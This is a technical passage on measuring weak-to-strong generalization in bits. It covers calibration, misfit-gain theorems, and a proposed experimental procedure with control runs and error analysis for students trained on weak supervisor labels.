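An experiment by Burns and colleagues comes close to this measurement, although they report accuracy, not bits. They froze each model and used gold labels to train a simple classifier on its internal features. Across several language tasks, the classifier averaged 72% accuracy with the base model's features and 78% with those of a model fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on gold labels gave 82%, so the weak labels had closed 60% of the gap. The 78% was also noticeably better than the accuracy of the weakly trained model's own answers. A student can therefore hold information about the truth that its answers don't show, and a measure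 that lets the student adapt to gold labels is more likely to detect it.

#### The calibration trap

Suppose a supervisor's labels match the truth 80% of the time and its errors are random. A student trained well on these labels should always identify the correct answer but give it only 80% confidence. Encoding the gold labels with the student's predictions then takes 0.32 bits per label, or 3,219 bits for 10,000 labels. Someone who looked only at this codelength would conclude that the student had a good deal left to learn.

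Rescaling the student's confidence fixes this. After the student has answered 100 gold questions correctly, a cautious estimate of its reliability is 101/102, or about 99%. At that confidence, each later label takes 0.014 bits. It is better to limit the fitted temperature, because otherwise 100 correct answers would push the confidence to 100%, and a single later mistake would take infinitely many bits. Training the student further on the gold labels, as L_IT does, also corrects its confidence, but more slowly. In the running example, confidence explains little of the loss, since raising it from 79% to 88% would lower the codelength only from 0.57 to 0.53 bits.

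Students might be expected to inherit their supervisor's calibration, and Yao and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. For yes/no questions, their result limits the difference between the two models' calibration errors to

√(1 − e^(−D))

where calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and D is the KL divergence of the student from the supervisor, D(supervisor‖student), in nats. The bound is very loose. At D = 0.1 it allows a difference of 31 percentage points, and guaranteeing a difference of at most 5 points requires D to be about 0.0025. A well-calibrated supervisor is therefore no substitute for checking the student.

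In their experiments, larger students tended to be worse calibrated, and for a given student, calibration error first fell and then rose as the supervisor got larger. With more passes over the weak labels, calibration improved while accuracy fell. A student's codelength on gold labels could therefore improve even as the student loses knowledge of the task, which is another reason to rescale confidence before comparing checkpoints.

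### Splitting the weak labels by whether the supervisor was right

A second remedy is to keep the weak labels but score the right and wrong ones separately, as Burns and colleagues did when measuring student–supervisor agreement. One could also track each group's codelength, in bits, over a training run, but this is a proposed extension of their analysis, not an established method.

The student in the earlier example, which always assigns 80% probability to the true label, needs 0.32 bits to encode a correct weak label and 2.32 bits to encode a wrong one. The high codelength on wrong labels is a good sign, because the student would have given a different answer. A perfect imitator of the supervisor needs almost no bits for either kind of label.

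For the running example, the split might develop as follows, with invented values for the intermediate students:

| Weak labels trained on | Bits per right label | Bits per wrong label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.800 | 1.300 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.490 | 1.840 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.495 | 1.726 | 0.74 |

Up to 1,000 labels, the right labels come to take fewer bits to encode and the wrong ones more, so the student is learning the task. After that, the number of bits for right labels stays about the same, while the number for wrong labels falls. One label in five is wrong, so a fall of 0.11 bits per wrong label accounts for the whole 0.02-bit improvement in the average.

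That small improvement made up 180 of the student's 350 bits of EDL, so more than half of the "absorbed" information in this example comes from predicting the supervisor's mistakes better. If each student's confidence matches how often it agrees with the weak labels, these figures imply that its accuracy on gold labels fell from about 90% to 88% over the last 9,000 labels, even as its loss on weak labels improved.

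Codelength on wrong labels can fall even when the student isn't imitating the supervisor's errors. If the student's confidence dropped from 90% to 80%, its codelength on the wrong labels it disagrees with would fall from 3.32 to 2.32 bits without any of its answers changing. Its codelength on the right labels it agrees with would rise from 0.15 to 0.32 bits. It therefore helps to look at both columns and at the share of wrong labels the student agrees with. In the example, that share rises from 19% after 1,000 labels to 27.5% after 10,000, so the student's answers have changed.

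A student can share a supervisor's error without having copied it. Some questions are hard for both, and when there are only two possible answers, a student and supervisor that both get a question wrong must give the same answer. The copy of the student trained on gold labels helps identify imitation because it wasn't trained on the supervisor's mistakes. In 10,000 questions, the weakly trained student repeats 550 of the supervisor's 2,000 errors, while the gold-trained copy makes 400 errors in total. Even if all 400 are among those 550 questions, the copy correctly answers at least 150 of them, so imitation is the likely explanation for the student's errors on those 150.

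The split requires a fair number of gold labels, because only the questions the supervisor got wrong count toward the average for wrong labels. With 1,000 gold labels, about 200 weak labels are wrong, and the standard error on their average codelength is about 0.06 bits. As with EDL, scoring every checkpoint on the same questions reduces the noise.

### Disagreement as a measure of gain

Misfit, which is how much the student disagrees with its supervisor, can be measured without gold labels. Several theorems link misfit to the student's gain over the supervisor, and the running example shows why such a link needs assumptions. The student disagrees with the supervisor on 21% of questions. It corrects a mistake on 14.5% and makes a new one on 6.5%, so its accuracy is 8 points higher than the supervisor's. With the same 21% disagreement, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 59% to 99%.

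#### Squared loss

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved the original result for models that predict a number. Let g be the truth, w the supervisor's prediction and s the student's. Then, averaging over inputs,

E(g − s)² ≤ E(g − w)² − E(s − w)²

The last term is the misfit, so the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least that amount. The theorem makes three assumptions:

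- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds when training changes only a final linear layer.
- The truth is in that set, an assumption called realizability.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Take a small step from the student towards the truth. By convexity the new function is still in the set, so it can't be closer to the supervisor than the student is. This is only possible if

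E[(g − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0

Writing g − w as (g − s) + (s − w) and squaring gives

E(g − w)² = E(g − s)² + E(s − w)² + 2E[(g − s)(s − w)]

and since the last term isn't negative, the theorem follows.

For a linear layer without constraints, that last term is exactly zero. Suppose the supervisor's error has two uncorrelated parts, one that the student's layer can represent, with a mean square of 9, and one that it can't, with a mean square of 16. The student copies the first part and drops the second. Its mean squared error is 9, compared with the supervisor's 25, so the gain is 16, which is also the misfit. The gain comes entirely from the student's inability to imitate part of the error, so a student that could represent the supervisor exactly would copy all of the error and gain nothing.

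In tests on artificial data, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. When the student can represent the truth and the layer is linear, this match follows from the algebra, so that test mostly confirms that training worked. The match also held when the student could only approximate the truth, which is better evidence. A second theorem covers this case by adding error terms for the part of the truth that the student can't represent and for the finite number of labels. The label error terms shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

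On real data about the physical properties of molecules, misfit tracked the gain but overstated it in the results that give exact figures. Those figures come from a dataset on how readily molecules dissolve in fat, where eight supervisors trained the same student. Ignoring the extra error terms, the student's error should be at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. It exceeded this limit by 0.04 to 0.17 in all eight cases, with errors of about 1.1 to 1.2. The limit was still useful for choosing among the students, because the student with the lowest limit also had the lowest true error. But calculating it requires the supervisor's true error, and therefore gold labels.

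Charikar and colleagues also show most clearly that misfit doesn't always mean gain. When they swapped the two models, so that the better one supervised the worse one, the plots became mirror images of the originals. The supervisor's labels were nearly correct, so almost every disagreement was the student's mistake, and the larger the misfit, the further the student fell below its supervisor. They saw the same reversal without a swap when they pretrained both models on very little data, because the larger model then learned worse features than the smaller one. The experimenter therefore has to know which model understands the task better, and can't infer this from size alone.

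#### KL divergence

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification. With every term averaged over questions, their inequality is

H(truth, student) ≤ H(truth, supervisor) − D(student‖supervisor)

where H is cross-entropy. The student comes first in the KL divergence, and training has to minimize the divergence in that direction. Ordinary training on weak labels puts the supervisor first, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The student-first divergence is also infinite for hard labels, which give one of the answers a probability of zero, unless the student is equally certain. The measure therefore needs the supervisor's probabilities.

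The theorem again assumes convexity and realizability. The usual final layer for classification doesn't satisfy convexity, because averaging the probabilities from two such layers generally gives predictions that no single layer can make. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training a weighted average of k layers, which adds an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

They tested this with the smallest GPT-2 model supervising three larger ones on four language datasets, training only the final layers, with k = 100. Larger students had more misfit and lower loss on gold labels, as expected. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, the opposite of what the theorem implies. They attribute this mainly to the truth not being realizable, since even students trained on gold labels had a substantial loss. When they replaced the truth with the predictions of the best gold-trained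 student, misfit tracked the gain much more closely. That supports their explanation, but the replacement also requires gold labels. They also stress that a lower loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

The running example has the same problem. Suppose the supervisor always gives its answer a probability of 80%. Its loss on gold labels is 0.72 bits and the student's is 0.57, a gain of 0.15 bits. The misfit, with the student first, is 0.24 bits. Someone who applied the theorem without checking its assumptions would overstate the gain by more than half.

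Yao and colleagues proved a similar inequality for regression, again assuming convexity, by rescaling each model's outputs over all inputs into one probability distribution. Their result for classification is weaker but assumes neither convexity nor realizability. It shows that the student's error can be above or below the supervisor's by at most a constant times √D(supervisor‖student). The student therefore can't improve on the supervisor without disagreeing with it, but the bound allows a given amount of disagreement to produce a loss as large as the gain.

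#### Dropping convexity

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), neither convexity nor realizability is necessary. The theorem covers squared loss, KL divergence and the other members of a family called Bregman divergences, and it averages over the randomness in training both models:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + ε

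Here ε is the student's typical distance from the truth multiplied by its typical distance from an average supervisor. We would get this average by repeating the whole experiment many times and averaging the predictions of every supervisor that led to this particular student. (With KL divergence, the average is over log-probabilities.) If the student matches the average, ε is zero and the gain equals the misfit.

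This fits the idea that a good student ignores the quirks of one supervisor. If so much information about those quirks passes into the student that we can identify the supervisor from the student's weights, the average includes only that supervisor. For squared loss, the theorem then reduces to the triangle inequality, which does not guarantee any gain.

Xu and colleagues work out one case in full, in which a very large student learns from a linear supervisor. If there are half as many weak labels as supervisor weights, the misfit approaches half its maximum while ε goes to zero, so the student gains. As the number of labels approaches the number of weights, both the misfit and the gain shrink to zero. This result quantifies how the student benefits from learning only part of the signal, though just for a simple linear model.

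Their experiments on language models support the role of averaging. Students trained on the combined predictions of several supervisors, each fine-tuned on different data, had lower loss than students of a single supervisor. They also tried reverse cross-entropy, which takes the student's distribution as its first argument, as the KL theorem requires. Using it for the labels where the supervisor was least confident raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons with ordinary cross-entropy, by 0.03 to 3.2 points.

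The theorem has the same limitation as the others when used as a measurement. Misfit is easy to compute without gold labels, but ε depends on the truth and on supervisors that nobody trained. A companion inequality covers the direction used in ordinary training, but it measures error as D(student‖truth), which is infinite for hard gold labels unless the student always puts all its probability on the correct label.

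Misfit does not always mean gain. For example, the untrained base model disagrees with the supervisor on about half of the questions and has learned nothing. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves more generally that agreement alone can't identify how valuable a supervisor is to a particular student. That value depends on the error that remains in the student after training. In general, neither the supervisor's error rate nor agreement on unlabelled questions determines that error.

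Similarity between the models *before* training may still help to predict the gain, because a supervisor whose knowledge differs from the student's can teach it more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined this with 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original language tasks, and *Accuracy Is Not Value* cites it as evidence that complementary knowledge matters in addition to the supervisor's accuracy. Measuring this similarity could help an experimenter choose a supervisor, but finding out what the student learned still requires gold labels.

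## Setting up a weak-to-strong experiment that reports bits

Nobody seems to have published a weak-to-strong experiment that reports its results in bits, although the preprint searches behind this claim weren't exhaustive. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) described information-theoretic analysis of the setting as "largely underexplored". *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) argues that a student's weights shouldn't hold too much information about its weak training set, but supports this with bounds, not measured codelengths. *Bits That Count* measures excess description length (EDL) in real fine-tuning, though apparently not with weak supervision. The procedure below is therefore a proposal. Researchers have used most of its parts separately, but probably not together.

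### The procedure

The running example needs five sets of questions:

| Set | Questions | Labels | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's training set | 500 | gold | training the supervisor |
| Student's training set | 10,000 | weak | codelength and training |
| Validation set | 1,000 | weak | stopping and temperature |
| Fresh weak set | 10,000 | weak | EDL |
| Gold set | 1,000 | gold and weak | accuracy and information transfer (L_IT) |

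The steps are:

1. Fix the recipe before looking at any results. It includes the base model, optimizer, learning rates, batch size, number of passes, data order and stopping rule. Blier and Ollivier allow any training procedure in a prequential code as long as it has an explicit stopping criterion. Any tuning should happen on other tasks. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods only on smaller models and eight datasets, which left GPT-4 and most of the datasets untouched.
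2. Split the questions, keeping related ones in the same set. If two questions share a passage and land on different sides of the split, the "fresh" label isn't really fresh.
3. Train the supervisor and have it label the other four sets. Its most probable answer makes the simplest label, since a soft label has no single codelength.
4. Score the base model on the fresh weak set and the gold set.
5. Make the first pass over the training set. Before each update, record the codelength of the batch with dropout switched off, counting only the probability on the permitted answers. Save copies of the student along the way, more often near the start.
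6. Finish training, using nothing but weak validation labels to decide when to stop.
7. Fit the temperature on the validation set and score the final student on the fresh weak set, which gives EDL. Then score it on the gold set, separating questions the supervisor got right from those it got wrong. Afterwards, encode the gold set from the base model and from the student to get L_IT, with the same number of gold labels for every student.
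8. Repeat everything from step 2 with new seeds and, if possible, new training questions.

Some of the original experiments came close to this procedure but didn't record bits. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues made a single pass in batches of 220 comparisons and didn't stop early, so an ordinary training log from such a run would contain nearly everything step 5 requires. The language tasks used two passes and chess used five, so only the first pass in those logs would count.

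### Control runs

Four more runs use the same questions in the same order, with different labels:

| Labels | Expected result | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | accuracy well above the supervisor's | the recipe can't teach this task to this student |
| Gold, with 20% flipped at random | final loss no lower than 0.722 bits | the bits come from label noise alone |
| Weak, shuffled among the questions | about 10,000 bits in total, EDL near zero | the log leaks labels, or training produces bits by itself |
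| Correct format, unrelated to the task | EDL equal to the bits for the format | the student only learned how to write an answer |

The gold run, which also sets the ceiling for the performance gap recovered (PGR), requires gold labels for all 10,000 training questions, so the full procedure works only for tasks that people can already grade.

The run with random flips is the most useful addition for interpreting EDL. Its labels are right as often as the supervisor's, but no student can predict where the errors fall. Noise slows learning and can raise EDL, so if we compared the weak run with a clean gold run, we would confuse slow learning with imitation. Comparing the weak run with the flipped run avoids this. If the student's loss on fresh labels is 0.70 bits in the weak run and 0.73 bits in the flipped run, the student must be predicting some of the supervisor's mistakes.

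The shuffled run should also use a shuffled fresh set. This run is a sensitive check because a student at 50% confidence has a code length of exactly 1 bit per label, whatever the label is. Sampling error almost disappears, so an EDL of even 50 bits would need explaining.

For yes/no labels, the shuffled run can also serve as the format control, since shuffled labels still show the student what an answer looks like. The experimenter scores this run twice, first over all possible strings and then over only the two permitted answers. In the earlier example where the format adds 100 bits, the EDL would be about 100 bits over all strings and about zero over the two answers. If the main run gives 450 bits over all strings, about 350 of them come from learning the task.

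### Comparing labels with written answers

A supervisor could also write out its answers. Suppose the student needs 0.5 bits per token on average to predict a 200-token answer, or 100 bits in all. About 78 written answers then match the 7,750 bits of the 10,000 labels. This is one of several ways to make the comparison. To see the others, suppose a human supervisor takes 10 seconds to choose yes or no and 5 minutes to write an answer:

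| What the comparison holds fixed | Yes/no labels | Written answers | Bits in the written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codelength | 10,000 | 78 | 7,800 |
| Supervisor's time (28 hours) | 10,000 | 333 | 33,300 |
| Number of questions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Matching by codelength shows which signal does more per bit that the student couldn't predict. Matching by number of questions gives both students the same coverage of the task, but the written answers then supply about 129 times as many bits. Matching by time is closest to what someone paying for supervision wants to know, and codelength can't substitute for it. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) similarly distinguishes forecasting a fixed stream of responses, which prequential coding measures, from the amount of useful supervision a teacher supplies.

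When the two signals are matched by codelength, most of the 100 bits in each written answer probably describe wording. Each answer contains one verdict, which is worth at most 1 bit on average. If the supervisor's errors are random, the verdicts in 78 answers carry about 22 bits about the truth, compared with 2,780 bits for the labels. If the written answers still win, the reasoning must have helped. We would learn very little from a loss, because nearly all the bits the student received may have described the supervisor's prose style.

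The number of answers needed to match the labels in bits also depends on the supervisor's wording. If the supervisor put the same reasoning into a fixed template and the codelength dropped to 20 bits per answer, it would take 388 answers to match the labels instead of 78. The student would then see five times as many questions, even though each answer would contain the same reasoning as before.

Another practical problem is that, in batches of 32, one pass gives 313 updates on the labels but only three on the written answers. Further passes add no label bits, but the student would need more than a hundred passes over the written answers to match the 313 updates, and by then it would have memorized them. Smaller batches help, but they change the training recipe.

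I would train students on several amounts of each signal and plot the same outcome separately against codelength, number of questions and supervisor time. The outcome can be L_IT on the gold yes/no set, which works for both kinds of student because Zhang and colleagues define L_IT for a separate dataset that may come from a different task than the training data. EDL on the training signal wouldn't work, because for written answers it includes style. A student that learned from written answers may first need its probabilities rescaled so that those of the two permitted answers sum to one.

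### How precise EDL can be

EDL subtracts one large number from another, so small errors in either matter. In the running example, the codelength of a single label has a standard deviation of about 0.8 bits. With n training labels and m fresh labels,

error in EDL ≈ 0.8 × √(n + n²/m)

The first term comes from the particular labels in the training sequence, and the second comes from the fresh set. For n = 10,000 the errors in bits are:

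| Fresh labels | From the fresh set | From the training sequence | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 179 | 80 | 196 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 80 | 113 |
| 52,000 | 35 | 80 | 87 |

With 2,000 fresh labels, an EDL of 350 bits is less than two standard errors from zero. Reducing the fresh-set error to 35 bits, a tenth of the EDL, takes about 52,000 labels. A supervisor model can produce that many overnight if there are enough questions, but a person can't. Even with that many labels, the training sequence would still contribute 80 bits of error.

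Each repeat of the run needs its own fresh labels and, ideally, its own training questions. Suppose five students train on different questions but are all tested on the same 2,000 fresh labels. If they make similar predictions, the fresh-set error is the same for all five, and averaging lowers the combined error only from 196 to about 183 bits. Reshuffling one training set helps even less, because any excess of wrong labels remains in the set regardless of order.

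The saved copies of the student offer a cheaper improvement. As mentioned earlier, scoring all of them on the same fresh labels lets much of the noise cancel. The last block matters most, since it multiplies the difference between two students by 9,000. Suppose the student trained on 1,000 labels and the final student give different answers to 5% of questions. Their codelengths differ by about 1.9 bits on those questions and hardly at all on the rest, so the difference has a standard deviation of 1.9 × √0.05 = 0.42 bits. With 2,000 fresh labels the error for that block is

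9,000 × 0.42 / √2,000 ≈ 85 bits

and the other blocks add little. The same labels now give less than half the original error, and about 12,000 of them would bring it down to 35 bits. This works because the training losses, with their 80 bits of noise, no longer enter the calculation. It doesn't remove the real variation between students trained on different data, which is what the repeats are for.

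The formula assumes that labels are independent. Burns and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into yes/no ones by pairing each question with a correct and an incorrect candidate answer. If the two labels from a question always carried the same information, 2,000 fresh labels would count as only 1,000 independent ones, and the fresh-set error would rise from 179 to 253 bits. Computing the error over questions instead of labels accounts for this dependence.

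A test set large enough to measure accuracy can be far too small to measure EDL. Burns and colleagues trained students on 50,000 chess puzzles and tested them on 5,000. If the loss per label has a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, which may be low for a chess move, the test set alone would give EDL a standard error of 566 bits.

More training data can make the EDL estimate less precise. EDL often levels off once the student has learned the task, as it does in Donoway and colleagues' coupon-collector model, while its error keeps growing at least as fast as √n. In the running example with 10,000 fresh labels, EDL is about 150 ± 27 bits after 1,000 training labels and 350 ± 113 bits after 10,000. Donoway and colleagues derive the same scaling but are too optimistic in concluding that the relative uncertainty in EDL per label vanishes as the dataset grows.

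Calculating L_IT doesn't involve scaling up a result from a small test set to the size of the training set. If the two codelengths of a label typically differ by about 0.4 bits, the error on the 151 bits measured on 1,000 gold labels would be roughly 15 bits.

### What goes wrong and how it shows

A negative EDL may only be noise. With 2,000 fresh labels, −100 bits is unremarkable, but −600 bits is a problem. If refitting the temperature brings the value back above zero, the student was overconfident. If it doesn't, the student may have become worse at the task, or the fresh questions may differ from the training questions. Donoway and colleagues list such a shift as one cause of a persistently nonzero EDL per label. The student trained on the first 1,000 labels can be used to test for a shift. It was not trained on the next 9,000 labels or the fresh set, so if there is no shift, its loss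 in bits per label should be about the same on both.

An early format spike is easy to recognize with balanced yes/no labels, because a student that gives both answers equal probability has a loss of only 1 bit per label. If the loss averages 3 bits over the first few batches, the base model is either putting probability on other strings or badly overconfident. Comparing the loss over all strings with the loss over the permitted answers distinguishes these cases. Burns and colleagues kept probability off other strings on the language tasks by replacing the model's output layer with one with two outputs.

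*Repeated epochs* cause trouble when the experimenter sums the loss over every pass. If the second pass averages 0.70 bits per label, the total becomes 14,750 bits, which is more than the 10,000 needed without any model. A sudden drop in the loss at the start of the second pass is a sign of memorization, and the sum should stop there. The number of passes also changes EDL when the sum is done correctly. If the loss on fresh labels is 0.75 bits after one pass and 0.74 after two, EDL rises from 250 to 350 bits although the student has received no new labels. Two EDL figures are therefore comparable only if the number of passes is the same or the experimenter varied it on purpose.

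Information from gold labels can enter through early stopping, and a few bits can have a large effect. Two passes over 10,000 labels in batches of 32 make about 626 updates, so specifying which one to stop at takes at most 9.3 bits. Yet choosing it by gold accuracy produced the 15-point gain in PGR described earlier. The weak codelength doesn't reveal this, but a stopping point that the weak validation loss doesn't explain, usually well before its minimum, is a sign of it. Looking at gold results while developing a method has a similar but slower effect. Burns and colleagues acknowledge doing so many times, which is why they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of method development.

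*Benchmark questions in the pretraining data* are harder to detect. The student may have been trained on the test question itself, along with its answer, which is a narrower worry than the one Burns and colleagues raise about similar questions in the pretraining data. This could have happened in their language tasks, which came from public datasets such as BoolQ and HellaSwag. A student that has memorized the answers needs very few weak labels to start giving them. This looks just like elicitation, and in a sense it is, although it brings out only a list of answers.

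An average codelength can hide memorized answers. The example's student averages 0.57 bits per gold label, but it would have the same average if it had memorized a fifth of the answers, at zero bits each, and needed 0.71 bits for each of the others, barely below the supervisor's 0.72. A histogram of the gold codelengths might show the memorized answers as a cluster near zero, though easy questions produce one too. Questions written after the model's pretraining ended are a better test. If the student does much worse on them than on old questions of the same difficulty, it has probably memorized some of the old answers.

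### The confidence loss

The auxiliary confidence loss that did so well on the language tasks needs separate treatment because it changes what the student learns without supplying any more labels. For each question, Burns and colleagues trained on

(1 − α) × (loss against the weak label) + α × (loss against the student's own answer)

where the student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to a definite yes or no. The weight α starts at zero, rises over the first 20% of training, and then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

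Anyone who has the student can compute the second term, so the sender sends no bits for it. But the combined loss isn't a codelength, so the experimenter has to log the loss against the weak label separately.

The term also makes the student overconfident about the weak labels. Suppose the supervisor is right 80% of the time with random errors, and the student has found all the correct answers. Ordinary training would leave it at 80% confidence. With α = 0.75, its average training target for the correct answer is

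0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95

and at 95% confidence, a fresh weak label takes 0.92 bits instead of 0.72. Over 10,000 labels that is about 2,000 extra bits, even though the student's answers are identical. In a two-pass run, α is still rising during the first 4,000 labels, so those labels are cheaper than they would be for the final student, and EDL can easily turn negative. A gold label, meanwhile, takes 0.07 bits instead of 0.32, so the student seems to know more about the truth. Fitting the temperature removes both effects. Any difference that remains comes from changed answers or from better knowledge of which answers are doubtful.

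Burns and colleagues also assumed that half the labels are yes. They set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of the answers in each batch come out as yes, which fits because they had balanced the datasets beforehand. Knowing that exactly half of 10,000 gold labels are yes provides only about 7 bits. They report that the balancing made little difference in most cases but helped significantly in a few.

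A student trained with the confidence loss should therefore have its own control, which shuffles the weak labels but keeps the confidence term. If the control's accuracy still rises above the base model's, training is reinforcing predictions the model already favored, with some help from the balancing. Only improvement beyond the control's can be credited to the weak labels. The comparison is worth running even if EDL isn't the main interest, because no count of label bits would have predicted how much the confidence loss raised PGR on the language tasks.
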